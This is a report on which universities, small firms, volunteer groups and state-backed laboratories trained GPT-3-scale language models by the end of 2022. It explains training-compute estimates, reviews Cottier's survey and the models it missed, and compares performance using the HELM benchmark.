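# Who has trained GPT-3-scale language models outside the large AI labs: universities, small firms and state-sponsored projects

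## What counts as a GPT-3-scale model?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, an American AI company, announced it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest earlier model of the same broad design had 17 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using part of a cluster of V100 chips that Microsoft provided.

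Earlier language models usually needed extra training on thousands of labelled examples to do a particular task well. GPT-3 could often manage with an instruction and a few dozen examples placed before the question. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, it reached 86.4 percent this way, against a previous best of 68.0. Readers had trouble telling its short news articles from human ones. It was still weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test material in the training text, they did not retrain the model because of the cost.

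OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, the model's trained parameters. Outsiders could send text to GPT-3 through a paid interface (an API) and get text back. That was enough for many purposes, but the owner of an interface decides who may use it, for what and at what price. Anyone who holds the weights can study the model's internals, alter it and run it without permission. OpenAI did not offer its API in China, and *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) describes the anxiety this caused there about being shut out of the technology. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimates that generating 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API, compared with about $240 in computing time for someone running a similar model independently.

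Who can train such a model matters for policy. If only a few companies can, a government that wants to attach conditions to training has only those companies to deal with, and everyone else depends on what they choose to release. Neither is true if a university or state laboratory can train one alone. Cottier also expects that a larger number of capable developers would increase competition and reduce caution, though he grants that it would let more people scrutinise the leaders. Fewer groups can train a model of this size than can use one. He estimated that even the largest practical use of a finished model would cost about a fifth of what it took to develop (range 10 to 68 percent).

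### Parameters, tokens and the rule of six

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much computation, adding about four more.

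For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15e23 FLOP (1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros). Brown and colleagues give 3.14e23 because they use an unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. They also express it as 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is what a machine running at 1e15 operations a second does in a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP, so one such machine would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

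The rule omits some computation, mainly attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. The fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues adds 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token to the forward pass. For GPT-3 that is 2 × 96 × 2,048 × 12,288, or 4.8 billion operations, only 1.4 percent of the 350 billion already counted. Researchers still use the short version, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls it the common approximation.

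A second method multiplies the number of chips by their theoretical peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Developers do not always publish their utilisation, and when they don't, the accuracy of the estimate depends on a guess at that figure.

Neither parameters nor tokens alone can measure compute, and parameters are especially misleading for mixture-of-experts models. Part of such a model consists of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Developers can add experts, and so parameters, with almost no extra computation per token. Anyone applying the rule of six to such a model has to count only the parameters active on each token.

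### Three bars that disagree

A model could count as GPT-3-scale because it has as many parameters as GPT-3, took as much compute to train, or performs as well. Ding and Xiao compiled figures for 26 large Chinese models, a few of which show how much the answer can depend on the measure used.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | dense | 175 billion | 3.1e23 | 1 |
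| PanGu-α | dense | 207 billion | 5.0e22 (rule of six) | about 1/6 |
| M6-10T | mixture of experts | 10 trillion | 5.5e21 | about 1/57 |
| WuDao 2.0 | a family of models | 1.75 trillion (advertised) | not known | not known |

M6-10T, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in October 2021, has 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained with about 1/57 of the compute. The compute figure may well be rough, but Alibaba used 512 V100 chips for ten days. Even at their full theoretical speed of 1.25e14 operations a second each, those chips could have done at most 5.5e22 FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-3's total.

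Parameter count can also mislead for dense models. The largest version of PanGu-α, from the Chinese technology company Huawei and its partners, has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but the team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion, or 5.0e22 FLOP. Ding and Xiao's figures are somewhat higher, up to 796 petaFLOP/s-days (6.9e22 FLOP), but still less than a quarter of GPT-3's.

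WuDao 2.0 is the case where the parameter count was most misleading. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit institute sponsored by the Chinese science ministry and the Beijing authorities, announced it in the summer of 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao found that the name covered a series of separate models: the language model CPM-2, in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion; the image generator CogView, with 4 billion; BriVL 2.0, which handles images and text; and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua University. No paper clearly describes the model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Without a token count or the number of active parameters, the rule of six cannot be applied, so the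 announcement alone is not enough to put WuDao 2.0 on a list of GPT-3-scale models. Its documented parts do not qualify it either. CogView took 2.7e22 FLOP and BriVL 2.0 took 9e21, and the dense CPM-2 would have needed about 1.5 trillion training tokens, five times as many as GPT-3, to reach even 1e23.

Performance is what people want a model for, but it is hard to use as the threshold because GPT-3's results vary with the test and the number of examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA it scored 76.2 percent with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with several. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent with several examples, while Google's T5-11B, which had a sixteenth of the parameters and about a tenth of the compute, scored 34.5 after extra training on that task. Few people would conclude that T5-11B was the more capable model in general. Comparison is also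 difficult across languages, because developers trained many of the Chinese models only on Chinese text and tested them only in Chinese.

The compute needed to match GPT-3's performance has also fallen over time. In March 2022 the London laboratory DeepMind published results on how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, which implied that GPT-3 had been too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Cottier calculated from DeepMind's formula that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3 does. Its training compute would be 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05e23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's.

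### Cottier's definition

In his survey for Rethink Priorities, Cottier uses training compute to set the threshold for a "GPT-3-like" model, which he defines as a dense neural network trained to predict text one token at a time using at least 1e23 FLOP. A longer version of the definition adds that the model must have been trained on enough data to roughly follow the established scaling laws, which excludes a very large network trained on very little text. This report uses "GPT-3-scale model" in the same sense.

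He concedes that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary and that developers can waste any amount of compute, but argues that they try not to because they are spending real money and want good results. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that a model's error at predicting text falls smoothly as compute rises. There is no agreed way to compare models fairly across many tasks, especially between English and Chinese, whereas an outsider can estimate compute from two facts that most papers state. These are good reasons to use compute in a survey that has to cover many developers with little information, but they are weaker if the question is what a particular model can do.

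A model can qualify with 1e23 FLOP of training compute, a little under a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. In the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, prediction error varies with compute to the power of −0.05, provided that the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. Cutting GPT-3's compute by a factor of 3.14 to reach the threshold should therefore raise the error by about 6 percent. By the same formula, the second-largest model in the GPT-3 series, with 13 billion parameters and 2.3e22 FLOP, should have an error about 14 percent higher than the largest. So the definition includes models that are probably a little weaker than GPT-3 but excludes those a full size class below.

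The choice of threshold affects who counts as having trained a GPT-3-scale model. Cottier estimates that the largest model from EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, took 9.3e22 FLOP to train, which is 7 percent below the threshold. That gap is well within the error of many such estimates, so it would be unwise to base a large conclusion on it.

### Copying GPT-3 and matching it

Some developers tried to reproduce GPT-3, while others trained models of similar size for their own purposes. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if its developer intended to reproduce a particular original, trained the new model from scratch with the same architecture, and came within two percentage points of the original on the benchmarks used to test both. By that standard he found one replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, which came two years after the original. He chose the two-point margin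 partly because Meta's researchers had described their model's performance as "comparable" to GPT-3's, so the margin is not wholly independent of the result.

Emulation means training a model of similar scale to GPT-3 without trying to reproduce it. A Chinese company that builds a large model for Chinese text is emulating GPT-3, and so is a laboratory that tries to beat it. Emulation is nearly as good as replication as evidence of who can train such a model, and there are many more examples of it. Counting only replications would mostly measure who wanted to copy GPT-3 rather than who could train a model of its scale.

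### Kinds of developer

The organisations that have trained such models, or tried to, or paid for them, fall into six groups.

- A large lab is a company research group with large computing clusters at its standing disposal, such as OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft.
- A small firm is a company that develops models without such clusters and rents or borrows its computing time. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs are examples.
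- A volunteer collective, such as EleutherAI, is a group of people who build models together without a common employer.
- A university takes part through its own professors, staff and students.
- A public research agency is a state body that funds research or runs shared computers and leaves the design and training of models to others.
- A state in-house laboratory is a government-controlled institute whose own staff design and train the model, whoever owns the chips.

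The clause about chips is there because chip ownership is a poor test of who trained a model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines, but people still consider it OpenAI's model. Many projects outside the large labs have also relied on compute sponsorship, in which a company or a state gives a team free or subsidised computing time instead of training a model itself.

The same institute can also belong to different groups in different projects. Ding and Xiao single out three state-sponsored laboratories in China, BAAI, Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Lab, which often fund models and sometimes build them. Peng Cheng Lab supplied computing support for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu, a role more like that of an agency with a supercomputer than an in-house laboratory. BAAI draws its people from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of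 Sciences, as well as from companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi, so one researcher may count as academic, state and industrial at once. Readers cannot tell from a paper's list of affiliations who wrote the training code, who kept the run going when chips failed, or who could have been replaced.

Cottier's conclusion depends on how one classifies such cases. He was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had "solely" developed a publicly known GPT-3-like model in the two years after GPT-3, and that every such model came from a company working on machine learning with more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration with one. Hugging Face, which had raised at least $40 million, counts as such a company, as does Google. A university team that did all the research and engineering itself, with a start-up as a partner, would not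 count as an exception.

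## Who had trained one by the end of 2022?

Ben Cottier looked for every publicly known model that might meet his definition, up to 1 September 2022, and judged that 13 did, including GPT-3 itself. Companies trained nine of the other twelve without a university or state partner, and four of those nine came from Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company. Mixed projects produced the remaining three: ERNIE 3.0 Titan, BLOOM and GLM-130B.

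Cottier studied nine models in more depth, including GPT-3 and two that did not meet his definition, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B. The project took about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022, and he consulted some 30 people, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. The depth of his research varied a good deal. He spent about two hours on GLM-130B and about half an hour searching for details of the largest HyperCLOVA model. On the cover sheet of his database, he warns that it is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable source.

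Based on these models, he is 85 percent confident that every publicly known case in the two years after GPT-3 involved a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, either alone or with a university, a state body or both. He counts a company with a dedicated machine-learning research team as a machine-learning company. That period strictly ends in May 2022, but he plainly means to include BLOOM and GLM-130B, which appeared that summer.

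The $10 million condition adds less to the claim than it seems to. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on computing for its GPT-3 copy, including trial runs, and a company that can spend that on one model will nearly always have $10 million. It is more informative that no university, volunteer group or state laboratory trained a model of this scale without a company.

The table lists his 13 models, the two near cases, and three models not in his survey (Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, YaLM-100B and Galactica). Dates show when the developer first made the model public. HyperCLOVA has two rows because its documented version differs from the one its developer announced.

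| Model | Date | Developer | Kind of actor | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Compute (FLOP) | At least 1e23? | Weights released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | large lab | 175 | 300 | 3.1e23 | yes | no |
| PanGu-α | Apr 2021 | Huawei and partners | company, state laboratory, university | 207 | 40 | 5.0e22 | no | smaller versions only |
| HyperCLOVA (204B) | May 2021 | Naver | large lab | 204 | not known | 5.4e22 to 6.9e23 | uncertain | no |
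| Jurassic-1 | Aug 2021 | AI21 Labs | small firm | 178 | 300 | 3.2e23 | yes | no |
| HyperCLOVA (82B) | Sep 2021 | Naver | large lab | 82 | 300 | 1.5e23 | yes | no |
| LaMDA-PT | Sep 2021 | Google | large lab | 137 | about 430 (implied) | 3.6e23 | yes | no |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | Microsoft, NVIDIA | two large labs | 530 | 270 | 8.6e23 | yes | no |
| Yuan 1.0 | Oct 2021 | Inspur | large lab | 245 | 180 | 2.6e23 to 3.5e23 | yes | no |
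| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Dec 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | company, state laboratory | 260 | unclear | unclear, probably near GPT-3's or above | probably | no |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | DeepMind | large lab | 280 | 300 | 5.0e23 to 6.3e23 | yes | no |
| Anthropic 52B | Dec 2021 | Anthropic | small firm | 52 | 400 | 1.2e23 | yes | no |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Feb 2022 | EleutherAI | volunteer collective | 20 | 472 | 5.7e22 to 9.3e22 | no | yes |
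| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | DeepMind | large lab | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9e23 | yes | no |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | Google | large lab | 540 | 780 | 2.5e24 | yes | no |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | large lab | 175 | 300 | 3.2e23 to 4.2e23 | yes | to approved researchers |
| YaLM-100B | Jun 2022 | Yandex | large lab | 100 | 300 | 1.8e23 | yes | yes |
| BLOOM | Jul 2022 | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | small firm, public agencies, academics | 176 | 366 | 3.9e23 | yes | yes |
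| GLM-130B | Aug 2022 | Tsinghua University, Zhipu.AI | university, small firm | 130 | 400 | 3.1e23 | yes | on application |
| Galactica | Nov 2022 | Meta | large lab | 120 | 450 | 3.2e23 | yes | yes |

### Why some compute figures differ by a third

The ranges for Gopher, Yuan 1.0 and OPT-175B probably have the same cause. A model's forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing all of them would take too much memory in a very large model, so the training program often discards most of them and recalculates them later. This adds roughly one forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token, so the rule of six becomes a rule of eight and the total rises by a third.

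Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), who introduced Gopher in *Scaling Language Models*, include this repeated work in their total of 6.31e23 FLOP and say that it adds 33 percent. Without it, the total would be about 4.7e23 FLOP, close to the 5.0e23 that the rule of six gives.

The published figure for Yuan 1.0 is 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.54e23 FLOP. With 245 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, the rule of six gives 2.65e23 and a rule of eight gives 3.53e23, so the developer almost certainly counted the repeated forward pass. For OPT-175B, Meta reported 992 chips, up to 147 teraFLOP/s (1.47e14 operations a second) per chip and about 33 days of continuous running, which multiply to 4.2e23 FLOP. This also matches the rule of eight, which gives 4.2e23, while the rule of six gives 3.15e23.

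The lower figures are better for comparison with the threshold because the repeated pass saves memory but adds nothing to the model's training. All three models exceed 1e23 by either figure.

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind was the first to follow OpenAI. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The training took 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips. DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before the GPT-3 paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that this work began soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

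Training Gopher was difficult even with the chips. Its parameters, and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each of them, took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory. Each chip core had 16 gibibytes, so storing these took at least 160 cores. Rae and colleagues split the model across chips inside groups of 1,024 and passed work from group to group in a pipeline. Only 51 percent of the chips' time went on the main matrix multiplications, while recomputing activations took 17 percent and the pipeline took 9 percent. They later found that the low-precision number format they had used for the parameters was too coarse, so many small updates were lost to rounding and some parameters did not change for many steps.

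Google had more chips than almost anyone but took longer to build a model that clearly beat GPT-3. Cottier estimates the delay at about 18 months, ending when PaLM finished training around November 2021, and attributes it to a lack of interest in scaling rather than a lack of means. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google had the resources to build a GPT-3 equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether it would have been a priority.

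Measured by training compute, though, Google had a GPT-3-scale model before PaLM. *LaMDA* (2022) puts the training compute of Google's 137-billion-parameter dialogue model at 3.55e23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's. This figure comes from running 1,024 TPUv3 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5 percent of their peak speed of 123 teraFLOP/s each. Google had already used LaMDA-PT, the same model before its extra training for dialogue, in a paper published in September 2021. Cottier includes LaMDA-PT in his 13, although he thinks it probably performs worse than GPT-3.

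By the rule of six, training PaLM took 6 × 540 billion parameters × 780 billion tokens, or 2.5e24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's total. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy that estimates the carbon emissions of large models, quotes Google as saying that it used 6,144 TPUv4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336. The total is 8.4 million chip-hours, compared with 3.8 million on older, slower chips for Gopher. Nobody outside the largest companies published a model trained on a similar scale before the end of 2022.

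### Naver, Inspur and the largest dense model of 2021

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, was the first company after OpenAI to announce a model of this kind, presenting HyperCLOVA in May 2021. DeepMind's Gopher already existed, but DeepMind had not yet announced it. Naver had a practical reason to train its own model because Korean made up less than 0.02 percent of GPT-3's training text by character count, and Naver owned a huge stock of Korean writing. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 562 billion tokens, almost half of it from Naver's blogs.

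Estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute differ by a factor of nearly 13. Naver announced a version with 204 billion parameters but gave few details. The Akronomicon, an online database of large models, listed its compute as 630 petaFLOP/s-days (5.4e22 FLOP) without citing a source. Cottier made another estimate by multiplying 6 by 204 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens, which gives 6.85e23 FLOP. He settled on a rounded figure of 5e23 and was 50 percent confident that the model was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

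The high figure assumes that the model was trained once on the entire collection, but Kim and colleagues sampled from it. They trained their 82-billion-parameter version on 150 billion tokens for most experiments and on 300 billion for the version that Naver's product teams used. If the 204-billion-parameter version was also trained on 300 billion tokens, it took 3.7e23 FLOP. The Akronomicon's figure would mean only 44 billion tokens, about as few as PanGu-α was trained on.

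Naver had enough computing power for any of these, so its hardware does not settle the matter. The 82-billion-parameter version took 13.4 days to process 150 billion tokens on 1,024 A100 chips, the generation after GPT-3's V100s. At the same efficiency, the 204-billion-parameter version would have needed about 67 days for 300 billion tokens and 125 days for 560 billion. Naver had installed its new supercomputer in October 2020, about seven months before the announcement.

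Naver belongs on the list even without the larger model. Training the 82-billion-parameter version on 300 billion tokens took 6 × 82 billion × 300 billion, or 1.5e23 FLOP, which is comfortably above the threshold. The parameter and token counts come from the researchers who built the model, all of whom worked for Naver or its subsidiaries. They used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's free software for training across many chips.

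Inspur, a Chinese server maker, published Yuan 1.0 in October 2021. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) reports that the model was trained on 2,128 chips, using 5 terabytes of Chinese text filtered from 850 terabytes of raw web data. Cottier found no direct government or university help with the project, unlike with PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. A provincial state investment body is a major shareholder in Inspur's parent group, but that does not make Inspur a state laboratory. Yuan 1.0 is the clearest Chinese example of a firm training such a model with its own staff and machines.

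Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG in the same month. It had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which puts its training compute at 8.6e23 FLOP. Microsoft had already built the largest language model before GPT-3 and supplied the cluster used to train GPT-3, while NVIDIA made the chips and much of the software. Like most companies that trained their own models in 2021, they still relied a good deal on outsiders' work, and took much of their training text from the Pile, a public collection assembled by EleutherAI's volunteers.

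### Meta's copy of GPT-3

In a paper published in May 2022, Meta said its goal was to reproduce GPT-3, whereas everyone described so far was emulating it or trying to beat it. Meta's model, OPT-175B, has the same number of parameters and layers as GPT-3 and was trained on about the same number of tokens. It came out roughly 23 months after GPT-3.

The other declared attempts were much smaller. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Cottier about two more models. One, from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber, had 13 billion parameters and would have needed nearly 1.3 trillion training tokens to reach 1e23 FLOP. The other was a Japanese model with 6.8 billion parameters, probably made by one person.

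Most of the 23 months had passed before Meta began. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, ending with the finished model in January 2022. By then Meta had newer hardware than OpenAI had used. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts GPT-3's training at about 15 days on 10,000 V100 chips running at 24.6 teraFLOP/s each. Meta used a tenth as many chips, each running up to six times as fast.

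Meta also released its engineers' daily logbook of the run, something no other large lab had done for a model of this size. The run lasted about two months, although the computation needed only 33 days. Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service, and Meta estimated that the system restarted itself another 70 or more times.

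Besides the hardware problems, the model's error shot up several times when it should have been falling. The engineers usually went back to a saved copy from before the problem and lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). They also tried a simpler training algorithm mid-run, but progress stalled and they switched back. They had OpenAI's published settings throughout, so the logbook is good evidence that knowing how GPT-3 was built was not enough to build a similar model, even at a company with a thousand spare A100s.

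Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied and were approved. Rethink Priorities counts nine earlier GPT-3-like models from developers other than OpenAI and finds that none of those developers had made the weights widely available. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B's weights, and that more actors had access to them than had developed a GPT-3-like model themselves.

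### Models the survey missed

Cottier's list leaves out at least two models that qualify. One is Yandex's YaLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and generates text in Russian and English. Yandex, a Russian search company, reported training it on 300 billion tokens, using 800 A100 chips for about 65 days. The rule of six puts the training compute at 1.8e23 FLOP. At full theoretical speed the chips could have done 1.4e24 FLOP in that time, so Yandex's figures imply 13 percent utilisation, which is low but possible.

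The omission matters more for another of Cottier's claims. He named BLOOM and GLM-130B as the only GPT-3-like models he knew of, up to September 2022, that anyone could download. But Yandex had put YaLM-100B online in June 2022, about three weeks before BLOOM came out, under a licence that allows commercial use.

The second missing model came from Anthropic, an American company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, including several who had co-written the GPT-3 paper. In December 2021, Anthropic described a series of models trained on 400 billion tokens, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Training the largest model took 6 × 52 billion × 400 billion, or 1.25e23 FLOP. This model is easy to overlook because it has fewer than a third of GPT-3's parameters, and Anthropic presented it as a tool for safety research rather than as a rival to GPT-3.

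Too little has been published to tell whether three other companies reached the threshold, but we can calculate how many tokens each model would have needed.

| Company | Largest model by the end of 2022 | Tokens needed for 1e23 FLOP | Likely to qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere (Canada) | about 52 billion parameters | 320 billion | possibly |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | about 70 billion parameters | 240 billion | probably |
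| LG (South Korea) | EXAONE, 300 billion parameters | 56 billion | probably, if its text training counts |

Training runs of 300 billion tokens were common by then, so Aleph Alpha's model very likely qualifies and Cohere's is close to the threshold. LG announced EXAONE, a model for text and images, in December 2021. Even a short training run on text would have taken it past 1e23, but the definition requires that the computation be used for predicting text, and LG did not publish enough to show how much of it was.

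None of the five contradicts the 85 percent claim. Yandex and LG are very large companies. Anthropic had raised $124 million by the middle of 2021, and Cohere raised $125 million in early 2022 alone. Aleph Alpha had the least money of the five, but the €23 million it had raised in 2021 was still more than twice the minimum in the capital condition.

This test is weaker than it may sound, because all five are companies and could have disproved the claim only if they had little money. They do show that the survey was incomplete, since it certainly missed two of them and may have missed all five. It overlooked a Russian search company, so it might also have overlooked a university. However, the known projects closest to the threshold that were not run by a company are well documented, and the closest, GPT-NeoX-20B, falls below 1e23 on both available estimates.

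Cottier also skipped most models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. That was reasonable, since a model of that size needs 830 billion tokens to qualify and few developers used so many before 2022. The filter is less reliable for models like Amazon's AlexaTM 20B, published in August 2022, which was trained on about a trillion tokens and so falls near the threshold. Amazon trained it largely to repair damaged passages of text rather than to continue them, so it arguably fails the definition, and Amazon would not have been an exception to the claim anyway.

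The survey doesn't cover the last four months of 2022. In November, Meta published Galactica, a model for scientific text with 120 billion parameters and 450 billion training tokens (3.2e23 FLOP), and released the weights. Adding Galactica, YaLM-100B and Anthropic's model raises the count from 13 to 16, and Aleph Alpha's would probably make it 17.

### What a survey of published models cannot see

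DeepMind announced Gopher a year after training it. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine months and OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. If delays like Gopher's were typical, a survey that ended in September 2022 would have missed many of the models companies had trained since September 2021.

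At least two models trained before Cottier's cut-off were disclosed only later. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 and said it had finished training in August 2022, just before the cut-off. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it at the time. Neither company published its model's training compute. The number of companies able to train a GPT-3-scale model was therefore probably better known than the number of such models they had trained.

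Only a hidden model from a university, a volunteer group or a state laboratory would undermine Cottier's conclusion; hidden company models would not, however many there were. Universities and volunteer groups have little reason to hide a model, because they depend on publication for recognition and for their next grant or donation of computing time. A university team that had trained a GPT-3-scale model by itself in 2021 would have had one of the most noticed papers of the year. Some state laboratories do work in secret, however, and Cottier says he cannot rule out a classified project.

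Failures are even harder to find. Meta's logbook exists because the company's run eventually worked. A company that spent two months and a few million dollars on a run that never recovered from its errors would have had nothing to announce, and a laboratory that priced the project and gave up would have left even less evidence. The survey can therefore show that a certain kind of organisation succeeded, but not the success rate. When no university appears on the list, we cannot tell from that alone whether universities tried and failed, could not get the chips or never wanted to try.

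Cottier expected the gap to widen. He was 70 percent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than they had in the previous three years, because secrecy protects a commercial lead and attracts less attention from regulators.

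## Did these models perform as well as GPT-3?

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in ability. Until late 2022, it was hard to measure the difference because developers chose their own tests. According to Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), Google's T5-11B and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had not been evaluated on any of the same tests, and Yandex had published essentially no results for YaLM-100B.

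### Thirty models, one set of tests

In November 2022 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published HELM, a benchmark that put 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*). Its 16 core "scenarios", all in English, included answering questions about a passage, judging whether a film review is favourable, and summarising news articles. The team gave every model the same prompts, with up to five worked examples before the question, and repeated the runs with three different sets of examples. They scored accuracy and six other qualities, including robustness to typing errors and the toxicity of the output.

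Earlier work had tested the average model on only 18 percent of these scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised that to 96 percent. They spent $38,001 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 chip-hours for models they ran themselves. They couldn't test Gopher, LaMDA or PaLM because they had no access to them.

A win rate combines results from scenarios with different scoring scales. A model's accuracy win rate is the chance that it scored higher than a randomly chosen other model on a randomly chosen scenario. At 50 percent, it is as likely to score higher as lower. The measure ignores margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of twenty points. It also depends on which models are compared. At least half of the 30 models had 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the large models were often compared with weaker ones, and 55 percent is not a very high win rate for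 a large model.

The table shows each model's training compute and the band in which Liang and colleagues place its win rate. OpenAI sold access to the original GPT-3 under the name "Davinci".

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy win rate | Place among the 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 3.1e23 | 55% or more | top ten |
| OPT-175B | 3.2e23 | 55% or more | top ten, and first among the ten open models |
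| GLM-130B | 3.1e23 | 55% or more | top ten, below OPT-175B |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 3.2e23 | 55% or more | bottom of the top ten |
| BLOOM | 3.9e23 | 55% or more | bottom of the top ten |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7e22 to 9.3e22 | 55% or less | below the top ten |
| YaLM-100B | 1.8e23 | under 25% | far below the top ten |

GPT-3 and the four models trained with roughly the same compute all ranked in the top ten. BLOOM and Jurassic-1 Jumbo were at the bottom of the top ten, so they were presumably a little behind GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training compute was below the 1e23 FLOP threshold, ranked outside the top ten.

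YaLM-100B is the exception, losing more than three-quarters of its comparisons even though Yandex trained it with nearly twice the threshold compute. At least half of the other models had no more than a fifth of its parameters, so it must have lost to these smaller models more often than it beat them.

### How far to trust the ranking

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) tested how much HELM's ranking depended on the choice of scenarios. Using a slightly later version that covered 37 models, they drew 1,000 random samples from the 16 scenarios, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results each time. They concluded that another equally reasonable set of scenarios would quite likely have produced a different order. Changing the individual questions mattered much less, though neighbouring models still often swapped places. They also found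 that removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first, because a model's win rate counts its wins against every other model, including weak ones. It is therefore safer to rely on whether a model made the top ten than on its exact rank.

Prompts are another source of noise. On one scenario that asks questions about a given passage, GPT-3 scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 out of 100 with three different sets of worked examples in the prompt. A developer who ran GPT-3 with only the first set could have reported a model that beat it by twenty points, but that lead would have disappeared if GPT-3 were rerun with either of the other sets.

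The format of a multiple-choice question can matter even more. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text. OPT-175B scored 79.1 percent on it when Liang and colleagues showed it one candidate answer at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned. When they put all the answers in one prompt, it scored 30.2 percent, which is close to guessing.

### What the developers claimed

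Meta's researchers described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. In their own tests it largely matched GPT-3's published averages when the prompt contained no examples, but lagged when it contained one or more. HELM's results, which were obtained with examples in the prompt, broadly support the claim. On a set of artificial reasoning puzzles written in ordinary English, OPT-175B scored 29.4 percent, ahead of GPT-3 and second among text models, excluding those trained to write code. Few of the other models have evidence as good as this that they match GPT-3 in English.

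The GLM-130B paper reports that the model beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by four points on LAMBADA, and by about nine on a reduced version of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Cottier suspected that the developers had picked results that favored their model, since any developer has a reason to. But after a brief look, he thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3 overall.

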